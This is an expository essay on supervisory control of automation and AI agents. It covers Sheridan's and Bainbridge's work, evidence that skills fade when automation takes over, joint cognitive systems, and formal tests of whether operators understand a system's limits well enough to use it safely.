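# Cooperative cognition and supervisory control: how knowing a system's limits helps operators avoid danger

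## What supervisory control is and why a person is kept in it

In supervisory control, a person called the operator instructs an automatic system, monitors it and intervenes when needed, instead of doing the task by hand. Operators include pilots watching an autopilot, technicians in the control room of a chemical plant, drivers using cruise control, and people who have given a long job to an AI agent (an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools). Supervisory control is a topic in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together.

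Much of the vocabulary of supervisory control comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked on remotely operated machines. Early experiments and an early lunar craft showed how hard it is to steer a remote machine by hand when signals take time to travel. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that supervisory control offered a way around the delay by having the operator send a goal for a computer at the remote end to carry out.

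Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, gave a strict and a looser definition of supervisory control. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop. This means that the computer acts on the world, measures the result through its sensors and corrects its next action without human input. The looser sense also includes computers that only condense data for display, or that turn a command into detailed actions with no immediate feedback. The name comes from a comparison with a workplace, where a supervisor gives general directions and the staff work out the details and report back in summary. The simplest case in the report is a lift operator who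 sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing.

### The operator's functions

Adaptive cruise control, a car system that holds a set speed and slows to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead, fits the strict definition of supervisory control. Its sensors measure the gap and its computer controls the throttle and brakes, but it can brake only with limited force and respond only to what the sensors detect. Sheridan and Hennessy list five functions for the operator, all of which a driver performs on an ordinary motorway trip: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning from experience.

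Planning means deciding what to hand over and when to take it back. The driver might choose to use the system on the open motorway and switch it off before the city. Instructing means setting a speed and a following gap. While the car keeps its distance, the driver monitors it, which includes watching and making small corrections, such as lowering the set speed as traffic thickens. Intervening means interrupting the automatic control, for instance by braking hard when a lorry cuts in. Afterwards, the driver may have learned that the system reacts late to merging vehicles, and may plan to switch it off near busy junctions.

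These functions run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting follow each other within moments, an intervention leads to new instructions somewhat later, and learning feeds back into planning over a long period. In a later essay, *Automation*, Sheridan added diagnosing between monitoring and intervening. This addition is useful because a driver closing on the car in front has little time to work out whether the system has stopped detecting it or is about to brake.

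### Between manual control and full automation

In manual driving, the person closes the control loop by watching the gap to the car ahead shrink, easing off the accelerator and watching the gap grow again. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) describes two loops in supervisory control, a fast one between the computer and the process and a slower one that passes through the person. The person's work becomes intermittent and depends more on thought than on hand-eye coordination. Full automation removes the slower loop, so nobody is ready to correct the machine.

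*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remote-controlled undersea vehicles, sets out ten levels of automation. At the lowest, the person does all the deciding. A little higher, the computer works out the options and suggests one. At the fifth level, it selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the sixth, it informs the person in time to stop the action, and at the seventh, it acts and then reports. At the tenth, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

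Adaptive cruise control brakes without waiting for the driver's approval, so speed control ranks fairly high on this scale, while steering, in a car with no other aids, ranks at the bottom. A single rating for the whole car would hide that difference. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far to automate each. They also wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A driver with cruise control does less pedal work but has the new job of watching the cruise control.

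### Why a person remains

The usual reason designers do not aim for the tenth level everywhere is that they cannot foresee every situation. Sheridan, writing about work in space, observed that many tasks are too unpredictable for a preprogrammed machine, or so nearly unique that a special machine would cost too much. To design an automatic controller formally, an engineer also needs equations for how the process behaves and a numerical definition of good performance. Sheridan and Hennessy noted that engineers often have neither outside routine operation. Nuclear power stations of the time divided the work accordingly. Emergency safeguards started automatically in extreme conditions, but operators had to take the follow-up actions and manage the less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

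AI agents have not removed this reason, although they handle far more variety than the controllers of the 1980s. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to be flexible and to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible action sequences and failures in advance. Testing long chains of actions is also expensive. Someone therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it runs.

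People are also kept in the system for reasons that have little to do with foresight. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentioned that automating some modes of operation costs more than the product is worth, and that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. The EU AI Act now also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the ability to intervene and to override the output.

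### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, thought that dividing the work this way was self-defeating. Her paper, which deals mainly with process plants and flight decks, remains the standard statement of the problem.

A designer may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection, with the easy parts gone and little support for the hard ones. Broadly, the operator must still check that the automatic system is working and take over, or call someone who can, when it is not.

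Taking over requires manual skill. Bainbridge cited studies of process operators moving a plant from one output level to another. Experienced operators changed the output smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to do and when. A former expert who has only been watching may therefore have become a beginner again. Takeover is also a bad time to have a beginner in control, because something is probably wrong with the process and it needs unusual actions.

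It also requires knowledge, which has the same weakness. People quickly recall what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens. They don't retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

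Even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that a company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job properly. The operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. A good automatic controller can also mask a growing fault by compensating for it, so the operator sees nothing wrong until the trend is beyond control.

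Bainbridge's remedies included a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator, but she did not think they would solve everything. Operators cannot rehearse unknown faults on a simulator, and no manual can cover every event, so managers drill operators in following instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't cover a situation. The most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training because operators seldom have to intervene. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge saw no useful role for the operator. Such a system needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system.

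### Does skill fade with disuse?

Bainbridge based her argument on a small number of industrial and laboratory studies. Researchers have since measured the loss of skill more directly, with mixed results.

Casner, Geven and colleagues examined how prolonged use of cockpit automation affects pilots in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots' instrument scanning and handling of the controls stayed strong, even among those who said they seldom practised. Their thinking skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, had weakened. Bainbridge's argument therefore looks sounder on knowledge than on manual control, at least for pilots. This is still a concern, because a pilot has to work out what is happening before skill at the controls can help.

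A more disputed case comes from medicine, where software can now help doctors find growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software came into routine use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the share of examinations that found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study did not assign patients at random, so seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the patients before and after did differ in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas per examination did not drop significantly, which is hard to reconcile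 with a real loss of skill.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with the software, and measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For experienced doctors the share was 28.3% before and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after the software was removed, which was not a significant change from the start once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors. The trial included few doctors, and for the experienced group the odds ratio of 0.93 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a moderate decline remains possible. The doctors also kept handling the instrument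 and looking at the screen throughout, so they never stopped practising in the way that Bainbridge's plant operators did.

Evidence about beginners points more clearly towards harm, though it concerns skills that never form rather than skills that fade. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers, in which those with an AI assistant ended up with weaker understanding and debugging ability, especially if they used it passively. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants who asked for AI help did worse after it was withdrawn. How much they had reasoned for themselves mattered more than how often they had asked. Self-selection could explain part of this, since people who find puzzles hard have more reason to ask for help. Still, both results fit Bainbridge's concern about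 the generation that comes after the manual operators.

### What later authors say still holds

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) found that Bainbridge's main warnings were still valid forty years later, for both older automation and AI. Endsley cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing and to work with it correctly. The count does not measure how many accidents the same automation prevented. Endsley also describes the psychologist Christopher Wickens's "lumberjack effect", in which automation can improve results in routine conditions but worsen them in unusual ones. Endsley's own version, the "automation conundrum", is that the more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.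 Part of the cause is complacency, which means checking an automatic system less often than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant.

Endsley argues that AI adds two difficulties. Systems that learn from data contain no readable rules, so even their developers may not know which features of a situation drive the output. The systems can also change with further training, so what an operator learned about last year's version may no longer be true. Neither point depends on Endsley's 2023 judgements about what AI cannot do, some of which quickly became dated. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They acknowledge the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, but reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise.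 *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) is more cautious. It says that people can keep prompting and approving while paying only superficial attention, and that little research has examined how the quality of their oversight changes as they work.

### Limits, edge cases and mental models

Knowing where to look would help operators who cannot watch everything. A system limit is a condition or event beyond which the system no longer does its task reliably. One limit of adaptive cruise control is the hardest braking it can apply. An edge case is a situation at or beyond a limit, usually rare in normal use, such as a queue of stopped traffic just over the brow of a hill. A mental model is the operator's picture of what the system does, why it does it, and where it stops working.

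A mental model can be detailed and wrong. Sheridan kept these two properties apart by giving each its own measure. Knowledge, in this scheme, is how far a model narrows down the possibilities. If there are sixteen equally likely states and the operator is certain of one, that is worth log₂ 16 = 4 bits, whether or not the operator is right. Calibration is how well the model matches the truth, and one of Sheridan's measures of the mismatch is

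C = Σ q log₂ (q / p)

where p is the probability that the operator gives to each state, q is the true probability, and the sum runs over all the states. Suppose, with invented figures, that on a certain kind of bend the cruise control loses track of the car ahead one time in ten. A driver who expects exactly this scores zero. A driver who expects it one time in a thousand scores about 0.53 bits. For a driver who thinks it impossible the score is infinite, which Sheridan considered sensible, since under Bayes' rule for updating beliefs no amount of evidence can move a probability that starts at zero.

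The mental model matters because operators act on it. Sheridan and Hennessy stressed that operators' behaviour depends on how trustworthy a system seems to them, regardless of how trustworthy it is, and that they need an accurate view of its trustworthiness to divide the work correctly between themselves and the machine. An operator who knows a system's limits can therefore foresee its failures and act before they do harm. A driver who knows that the car may not brake for stopped traffic would slow down before the brow of a hill instead of waiting to see whether it brakes. Endsley cites research in which people compensated for an unreliable system by paying more attention when it was likely to have trouble.

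However, Endsley's review of 37 studies found that people's sense of how well they understand a situation corresponds very poorly to their actual understanding, so a driver may know the limit without realising that it is close. Bainbridge's point about training also applies, because nobody can teach operators about an undiscovered limit. For those cases, Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general strategies and having them practise solving problems with the information they have.

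## Cooperative cognition between operator and machine

A mental model is more useful when the machine displays information the operator can check it against. A driver may know that adaptive cruise control can lose track of the car ahead on a bend, but still has to find out whether it has done so on this bend. The driver can tell at a glance if the dashboard shows which vehicle the system is following, but if it shows only the set speed, the driver has to infer this from how the car behaves, and the gap to the car ahead may close before then.

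In cooperative cognition, an operator and a machine share the work of noticing, interpreting, deciding and checking. The term has no single agreed definition. Most of the ideas behind it come from research on joint cognitive systems, in which researchers treat operator and machine as one unit and study how well it performs.

### Joint cognitive systems

Hollnagel and Woods (1999), in *Cognitive systems engineering*, a reprint of a 1983 paper, proposed a new way of analysing people and machines together. Earlier work had dealt mainly with the physical and physiological side of the job. *Engineering cognitive systems* (2017) relays Hollnagel's later explanation that the name meant the engineering of cognitive systems, including joint ones, though it could also be read as systems engineering from a cognitive point of view.

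In *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods described a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and change its actions. People are cognitive systems, and Woods thought engineers were beginning to build artificial ones. A person and a program working on the same problem form a joint cognitive system. Woods wanted engineers to evaluate this joint system and aim to make it perform better than either the person or the program could alone.

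How well a technician and a program perform together depends on more than how often the program is right. Suppose a program correctly diagnoses 90 faults in 100. A technician who accepts every answer also gets 90 right. A technician who corrects five of the ten errors and changes nothing else gets 95. But if the same technician also overrules eight correct answers, the pair gets 87, fewer than the program alone. In this example, a technician who could tell the program's right answers from its wrong ones would help more than a slightly better program.

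### Giving answers or helping with the problem

Woods examined a hypothetical "computer consultant" built like some existing expert systems (programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists). The user starts a session, and the program asks for data and then proposes a solution. The user can ask for a justification, and either acts on the solution or overrides it. The user must also collect the data and carry out the decisions, because neither task has been automated. The designer's problem has become how to "use the human as an interface between the machine and its environment".

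The user also has to filter out bad solutions, and this design gives little help with that. Woods quotes a complaint about programs that lay out an integrated circuit on their own except for five wires, which the engineer has to connect. The engineer doesn't know why the program put everything else where it did, so they have to rethink the problem from the beginning.

A list of solutions with confidence scores is not much easier to use. The operator may need to act on a less likely fault first if it is far more dangerous than the most likely one. Woods also pointed out that such scores often give only a ranking, although they look like measurements, so a fault with a score of 0.8 is not necessarily twice as likely as one with a score of 0.4.

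The user is nevertheless responsible for the result. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, call this a double bind, because users can be blamed for rejecting advice that turns out to be correct, for following advice that turns out to be wrong, or for rightly distrusting the advice but then failing to solve the problem themselves. Woods expected users either to reject the program's answers routinely or to give up deciding for themselves. They could instead solve every problem independently and compare answers, but that repeats the work. Woods asked whether the user and program would be more reliable together if the program contributed something different.

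The alternative is a program that helps the user understand the problem. Woods drew on Alty and Coombs's studies of university computer users who asked human advisers for help. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser took control, asked for particular facts, thought for a while and announced a solution with little explanation. This usually solved the immediate problem, but often not the underlying one. In the more successful meetings, adviser and user shared control and worked out together which facts mattered. A good adviser could explain what an action would do, what side effects it might have and what had to be in place first.

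Woods thought that software could do similar work. A program could criticise the user's plan, for instance by warning that a necessary step was missing, or a display could make the structure of the problem visible. The evidence was indirect, since Alty and Coombs had studied human advisers. An experiment by Smith and Goodman, described by Woods and colleagues, gives the idea some support. People assembling an electrical circuit made more mistakes when they had only a list of steps than when the instructions also explained how the steps related to the device's structure and function.

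However, helping the user is not always the right design. Woods accepted that an automatic decision system is reasonable if the problem is a dangerous environment, and that a duplicate check may suit a person who is inconsistent or forgetful. Designers should first find out what is going wrong in the existing work, because "human diagnosis is not good enough" is too vague a reason to build a diagnostic machine.

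### Treating an answer as evidence

Even a machine that gives only a verdict can contribute to joint work if the operator treats the verdict as evidence. Woods and Sorkin modelled an automatic monitor and a person as two decision-makers in series. The monitor raises an alarm, and the person combines it with other information before deciding what to do. They found that the pair could do much better or much worse than the monitor alone, depending mainly on how readily the monitor raised an alarm, how busy the person was and how the person divided their attention.

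Bayes' rule shows why the monitor's threshold matters. If b is the share of checks in which a fault is present, h the chance of an alarm when there is a fault, and f the chance of an alarm when there is none, then

P(fault | alarm) = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

In an example that again uses invented figures, a fault is present in 1% of checks. If a monitor catches 90% of faults and gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy cases, about 15% of its alarms are correct. An engineer could set a stricter threshold, so that the monitor catches only 64% of faults but gives false alarms in just 0.5% of healthy cases. About 56% of its alarms would then be correct, but it would miss more faults.

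An operator who doesn't know how readily a monitor is set to raise alarms cannot tell how much an alarm means, or how reassuring its absence should be. If the monitor is set to raise alarms on weak evidence, a quick check is usually a sensible response. If it is set to require strong evidence, an alarm is more urgent, and the operator has more reason to keep looking when there is none. Woods reported that evidence from a biased monitor loses value rapidly, even if the monitor is good at telling faults from healthy states.

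### Technicians and a fault-finding expert system

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults in equipment. The system followed the answer-giving design. It controlled the diagnosis through questions and answers, and its designers assumed it could solve the problem if the technician supplied the correct data. A technician who wanted to reason about the fault had to do so separately, because the question-and-answer format had no place for it.

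According to Woods and colleagues, this form of cooperation proved very brittle when complications arose, such as novel situations, special conditions, slips in following the instructions, and bugs in the expert system itself. To recover from any of these, someone has to notice that the diagnosis has gone wrong. The design depends on the operator to catch the machine's mistakes, but a person who only answers questions is badly placed to notice them.

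*Behind Human Error* gives a nuclear power example in which accurate answers from an operator could mislead an expert system. When a steam generator tube breaks, radioactive water leaks from the reactor's cooling circuit into the secondary circuit, where radiation is an almost unmistakable sign of the break. But if the plant loses electrical power just before the break, the flow that carries radiation to the sensors may stop. The monitors then detect nothing, and the remaining signs fit several kinds of leak until the water level in one steam generator becomes abnormally high. The lack of a radiation signal delayed the diagnosis in real accidents and in simulations with experienced crews. An expert system that used only the operator's accurate report of "no radiation" could rule out the true cause. An operator who understood the sensors could explain why the reading was weak evidence.

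Written procedures can cause the same trouble without a computer. Woods and colleagues describe a study by Hirschhorn of a nuclear plant whose managers required workers to follow every procedure exactly. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, so workers developed a "covert work system" to get the job done. The plant's rules and the expert system both separated responsibility for the outcome from authority over the work. Woods and colleagues called the evidence on this separation limited but consistent, which is fair for a few studies in very different settings.

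Unlike that expert system, today's AI models let a technician volunteer a fact that the model did not ask for, question its reasoning or propose another cause. Conversation makes closer cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Someone who pastes in an error message and applies whatever fix comes back is still a data gatherer, and doesn't have to filter the answer unless something looks wrong.

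### What each side needs from the other

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, argue that designers should start from interdependence, or what each party relies on the other for. They criticise the habit of asking which level of automation a machine has reached. Knowing the level gives designers little guidance on what the machine and operator must exchange while they work.

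Klein and colleagues set ten challenges for making automation a "team player", including transparency, predictability and directability. Transparency, or observability, means the operator can tell what the machine is doing and why. Predictability means the operator can tell what it will do next. Directability means the operator can change what it does. A machine can have one of these qualities without the others. A car whose only control is an off switch may be easy to predict, but the driver cannot direct it to leave a larger gap in the rain.

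Johnson and colleagues analyzed the dependencies for a computer that finds options, selects an action, starts it and reports back. The table restates their analysis in plainer words.

| Step | What the operator relies on the computer for | What the computer relies on the operator for |
|---|---|---|
| Finding options | Its status and availability | A request, and information about the surroundings and the operator's own state |
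| Selecting an action | A ranked list of options and the factors behind the choice | A request and the operator's preferences |
| Starting the action | A proposed action, the reasons for it and a level of confidence | Approval and any constraints |
| Reporting | The state of the action and the surroundings, and an estimate of progress | What to report, when, how and to whom |

The right-hand column is easy to neglect. An operator may know that a road is closed or that a sensor was recently replaced, but the computer can't use that fact unless its designers provided a way to enter it. The operator's availability may also matter, because a request for approval is little use as a safeguard if it reaches someone dealing with another emergency.

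An action cannot go ahead until its hard dependencies are met, while soft dependencies are helpful but not required, such as a colleague saying "it has started to rain" or "I'm running late". Johnson and colleagues suggest that soft interdependence separates great teams from good ones, but they offer this as an observation, without experimental support. More messages are not always better, because each one takes some of the operator's attention, so the last row includes what to report and when.

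### Why limits have to be shared knowledge

Cooperative cognition depends on operator and machine each having a usable picture of the other's information and abilities, including, for the operator, the machine's limits. Woods and colleagues give the example of a pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood and may be unreliable when blood flow is poor. If it shows 80%, an anaesthetist has to decide whether the patient is short of oxygen or the reading is wrong. Knowing the limit gives the anaesthetist a reason to question the reading and ask whether this patient's blood flow is poor, although the answer might still leave both explanations open.

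An operator who knows a machine's limits has something specific to check, rather than just a general suspicion. Woods asked whether people could filter out bad answers by noticing that an answer looks odd for the type of problem, or by remembering that the machine usually goes wrong in that type of situation. The second method could work even when the answer looks normal. This was a research question, and Woods wrote that very little was known about how well people filter another decision-maker's solutions.

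A machine's limits also depend on the task and the situation. Johnson and colleagues make a similar point about autonomy using the robot cars in the Urban Challenge, a US competition for driverless vehicles. Some entries could follow a road but could not cope with traffic, so they were fully autonomous for the task of following an empty road but not for driving through a city. An operator who knows only that such a car "drives itself" does not know where to take over.

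Johnson and colleagues also separate two meanings of autonomy, a machine's ability to manage without help and its freedom from outside control. The distinction is useful for safety because a machine that is free to act in situations it cannot manage is dangerous. To restrict the machine's freedom to match its ability, an operator must know where that ability ends. The machine might help by signalling when it is near a limit it can detect, but only the operator's knowledge protects the pair from limits it cannot detect.

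### Subordinate, tool or teammate

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, argue that treating the machine as a subordinate, as supervisory control does, no longer suits systems built on foundation models (AI models trained on vast datasets and adaptable to many tasks). These systems process too much data too quickly for a person to follow. Their behaviour varies, so it is hard to say in advance what an abnormal action would look like or when someone should step in. They are also poor at recognising and communicating their limits. Yet the quality of their work depends heavily on people who write instructions, check results and correct them.

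Tsamados and colleagues call stepping in after something goes wrong "negative control". They prefer "positive control", in which the person contributes throughout and helps shape what the system does. They propose achieving this through human-machine teaming, in which people and machines change roles and tasks as the work develops. They say teaming has four requirements. Team members need a shared understanding of the task, their roles and each other's known capabilities and limits. They need to communicate well, including by reporting malfunctions. They must be able to commit to a course of action, so that any departure from it is noticeable. They also need conventions, which build up as they work together and make behaviour easier to predict.

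Teaming overlaps with supervision. Sheridan's supervisor also plans, instructs and learns from experience, and Tsamados and colleagues themselves list these functions. In that sense, writing and revising instructions for an AI model is a form of supervision. Tsamados and colleagues' stronger objection is that supervisory designs often fix the division of labour in advance and then work badly when the situation changes. Teaming doesn't solve the problem of speed, because a system that works too fast for a person to supervise also works too fast for a person to contribute to each step.

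There is little evidence from practice. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review by O'Neill and colleagues of 76 experiments on human-machine teams, most of them done in laboratories with simulated tasks such as search and rescue. Most such studies were also too short to show whether useful conventions develop. Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and add that research on teaming has focused more on performance than on control. They also accept that supervisory control could become the main approach again if AI systems became more predictable and easier to explain.

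One objection to calling a machine a teammate is that it can be given authority but cannot be morally accountable, as Tsamados and colleagues agree. Woods observed that people who refer a problem to a human specialist usually hand over authority and responsibility together. Treating a machine as an equal member of the team could therefore recreate the double bind, with the machine directing the work and the operator answering for it. Woods and colleagues quote a principle from Charles Billings, who wrote about automation in aviation, that people who remain responsible for safe operation "must retain effective authority".

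Another worry is that people may trust a machine teammate more than it has earned. Tsamados and colleagues expect the reverse, because a team with experience and settled conventions should be less prone to complacency, but they did not test this. People can defer too much to a human colleague as well as to an autopilot. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz recall the 1977 collision at Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which junior crew members' reluctance to challenge their captain was a contributing factor.

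Sellen and Horvitz mention that some people want AI confined to the role of a smart tool. This keeps responsibility clear, but "tool" is a poor description of a system that keeps acting while its user looks elsewhere. Such a system has to report its progress and problems even if it is called one. Sellen and Horvitz instead propose a co-pilot, which communicates, works towards shared goals and can take over tasks, but always under a human pilot who makes the critical decisions. They also suggest letting the machine monitor the person in some kinds of work, as a spellchecker does, since people are bad at monitoring for long periods.

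One can also want cooperation without claiming that the machine resembles a human colleague, as *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) does. It argues that people and machines will need to solve problems together in unpredictable settings, such as emergency management, because plans made in advance often fail there. NASA engineers had used similar language about fault-management software for space systems. Their guide, *Making intelligent systems team players*, aimed to make interaction between people and computers more effective, a goal that does not require anyone to regard the computer as an equal.

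*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* draws its strongest support for shared work from field studies of human teams in hospitals, transport control rooms and military operations. Team members kept track of each other's work while doing their own, and stepped into each other's roles when necessary. This was possible partly because they could see what their colleagues were doing and had some idea of when those colleagues would need help. An operator needs the same two things from a machine, whether the machine counts as a teammate or a tool.

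## What an operator needs to know about a system's limits

An operator can better tell when a machine will need help if they know which signs go with a limit and what the machine will do when it reaches that limit. A general warning is not enough. If a car's manual says only that adaptive cruise control "may not detect all vehicles", the driver has nothing particular to look for.

### Visible events, risky conditions and silent failures

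Some limits come with a visible event. If the car ahead brakes harder than the cruise control can, the driver sees brake lights and a shrinking gap. The driver needs only a simple rule here, which is to brake when the car ahead brakes hard.

Other limits depend on conditions that make failure more likely but not certain. Heavy rain can weaken a sensor, making the cruise control lose track of the car ahead more often, although most wet journeys pass without trouble. The driver needs a rough idea of how much the risk rises, which is slow to learn from experience. Suppose, for illustration, that the system loses the car ahead on one wet trip in 50. A driver then has an even chance of making 34 wet trips without seeing it happen, and could easily conclude that rain doesn't matter. The researchers Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee designed a display that shows drivers both kinds of limit as they drive.

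Failures also differ in whether they trigger a warning. If a blocked sensor sets off a chime, the driver mainly needs to know what the chime means and how to respond. If the system stops detecting the car ahead and speeds up without warning, the driver has to recognise the failure from their own car's behaviour. Drivers also need to know which failures trigger a warning, or they will infer too much from its absence. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) gives the example of a warning light for low brake fluid. While the light is off, the driver knows only that the fluid is above the critical level, and it may still be leaking. If the light might be broken, the driver doesn't know whether the fluid is above that level.

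A failure is hardest for the driver to catch when the system gives no warning and the conditions make failure more likely but not certain, because nothing prompts the driver to check when it happens.

### Comparing the machine with the operator's model

Every mental model leaves something out, so designers need a way to tell whether a simplified one is good enough. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and Degani propose a formal test. It requires four things: a description of the machine's states and the events that move it between them, the task, the display and controls, and the model of the machine that the user gets from manuals and training. The task is a list of the distinctions the user must track, such as whether an aircraft is climbing or flying level.

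The test runs the machine and the user's model side by side through every possible sequence of events. The model fails if the two reach an "error state", in which the machine's mode differs from the mode given by the model. It also fails if they reach a "blocking state", in which the display can show a change that the model doesn't include.

Heymann and Degani's main example is a simplified vehicle transmission. The driver pushes a lever up or down to change between low, medium and high speed. Within each speed, the transmission also shifts by itself between internal settings, for a total of eight states: L1 to L3, M1 and M2, and H1 to H3. The display shows only LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. The driver must know which speed the transmission is in and which it will enter next, but this is a problem in the low settings.

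| Actual state | Display | After an automatic up-shift | After the driver pushes the lever up |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | LOW | L2 | MEDIUM |
| L2 | LOW | L3 | MEDIUM |
| L3 | LOW | No higher setting | HIGH |

Suppose two drives begin in L1, and the transmission shifts up by itself once on the first and twice on the second. The driver has not touched the lever and the display has shown LOW throughout, so the driver has the same information on both drives. Any rule for predicting what the lever will do must therefore give the same answer on both. That answer will be wrong on one of them, because the lever leads to MEDIUM on the first drive and HIGH on the second.

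Neither closer attention nor a better memory would help. A driver who had read a full description of the transmission would know that the lever could have either effect, which is useful, but still couldn't predict which. If the driver could tell the setting from the sound of the engine, that sound would be part of the display.

Adding information to the display may not solve the problem. Heymann and Degani try a second design that splits LOW into LOW-1 and LOW-2. The lever should lead to MEDIUM from LOW-1 and to HIGH from LOW-2. The display changes from LOW-1 to LOW-2 when the transmission shifts up by itself. But after one automatic shift, the transmission is in L2 and the display shows LOW-2, so the driver expects the lever to lead to HIGH and gets MEDIUM instead.

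### Which details an operator can ignore

Nobody can know everything about a complex machine, so most of Heymann and Degani's work is a procedure for finding out what the user can safely ignore. Two states can share a label if the user doesn't need to tell them apart now and no later sequence of events could make the difference matter.

The procedure first marks every pair of states that belong to different speeds, since the driver has to tell those states apart. It then marks any pair from which the same event leads to a marked pair, and repeats this step until no new marks appear. The designer can merge any group of states in which every pair is unmarked.

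In the transmission, L2 and L3 get a mark because the lever leads from them to different speeds, and so do L1 and L3. L1 and L2 also get a mark. The lever leads to MEDIUM from both, but an automatic shift takes L1 to L2 and L2 to L3, which is a marked pair. After that shift, a driver who had merged L1 and L2 could not tell which speed the lever would select. M1 and M2 get no mark, and neither does any pair of the three high settings, so the driver needs to track five states instead of eight. In a second, abstract example, the procedure reduces a machine with nine states and 25 transitions to one with five states and 16 transitions.

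How much an operator must know depends on the task and on how the machine responds, and the operator may need only a simple model of a complicated machine. A driver using cruise control needs to know whether the system is currently following the car ahead, because that affects what the driver should do. The driver can ignore how the system processes its sensor signals if that never affects what the driver should do.

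The procedure depends on accurate descriptions of the machine and the task, so a user's model may pass the test and still be dangerous if engineers have overlooked something the machine can do. Heymann and Degani worked with machines that jump between separate states, and left timing and continuous quantities such as speed for later research. They also warn that the smallest correct model may not be intuitive. The test needs a complete list of states, and nobody can write one for AI models, whose limits are irregular.

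### Sound and adequate knowledge

Moses and Shamo approach the same problem by asking what an operator can know. In their framework, the operator starts with what the display shows and adds conclusions that a trained person draws automatically, such as which of two numbers is larger. The operator then applies rules from a mental model, such as the rule that an aircraft on final approach should have its landing gear down and locked. The framework allows only one round of these deductions because people controlling a system in real time can't work through long chains of reasoning.

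The operator's knowledge is "sound" if the displayed information, the automatic conclusions and the rules are all true. It is "adequate" if it is sound and also lets the operator recognise every unacceptable state. Writing B for "the system is in an unacceptable state" and K(B) for "the operator knows B", adequacy requires both

B ⇒ K(B) and K(B) ⇒ B

The first condition, adequacy, rules out missed problems, and the second, soundness, rules out false ones. Moses and Shamo imagine a designer who saves money by fitting an aircraft with a single "wheels up" light. When the light is off, the wheels may be locked down or still moving, and the pilot can land safely only if they are locked. The pilot's knowledge is sound because the light is accurate, but it is not adequate because the light doesn't distinguish between these two states.

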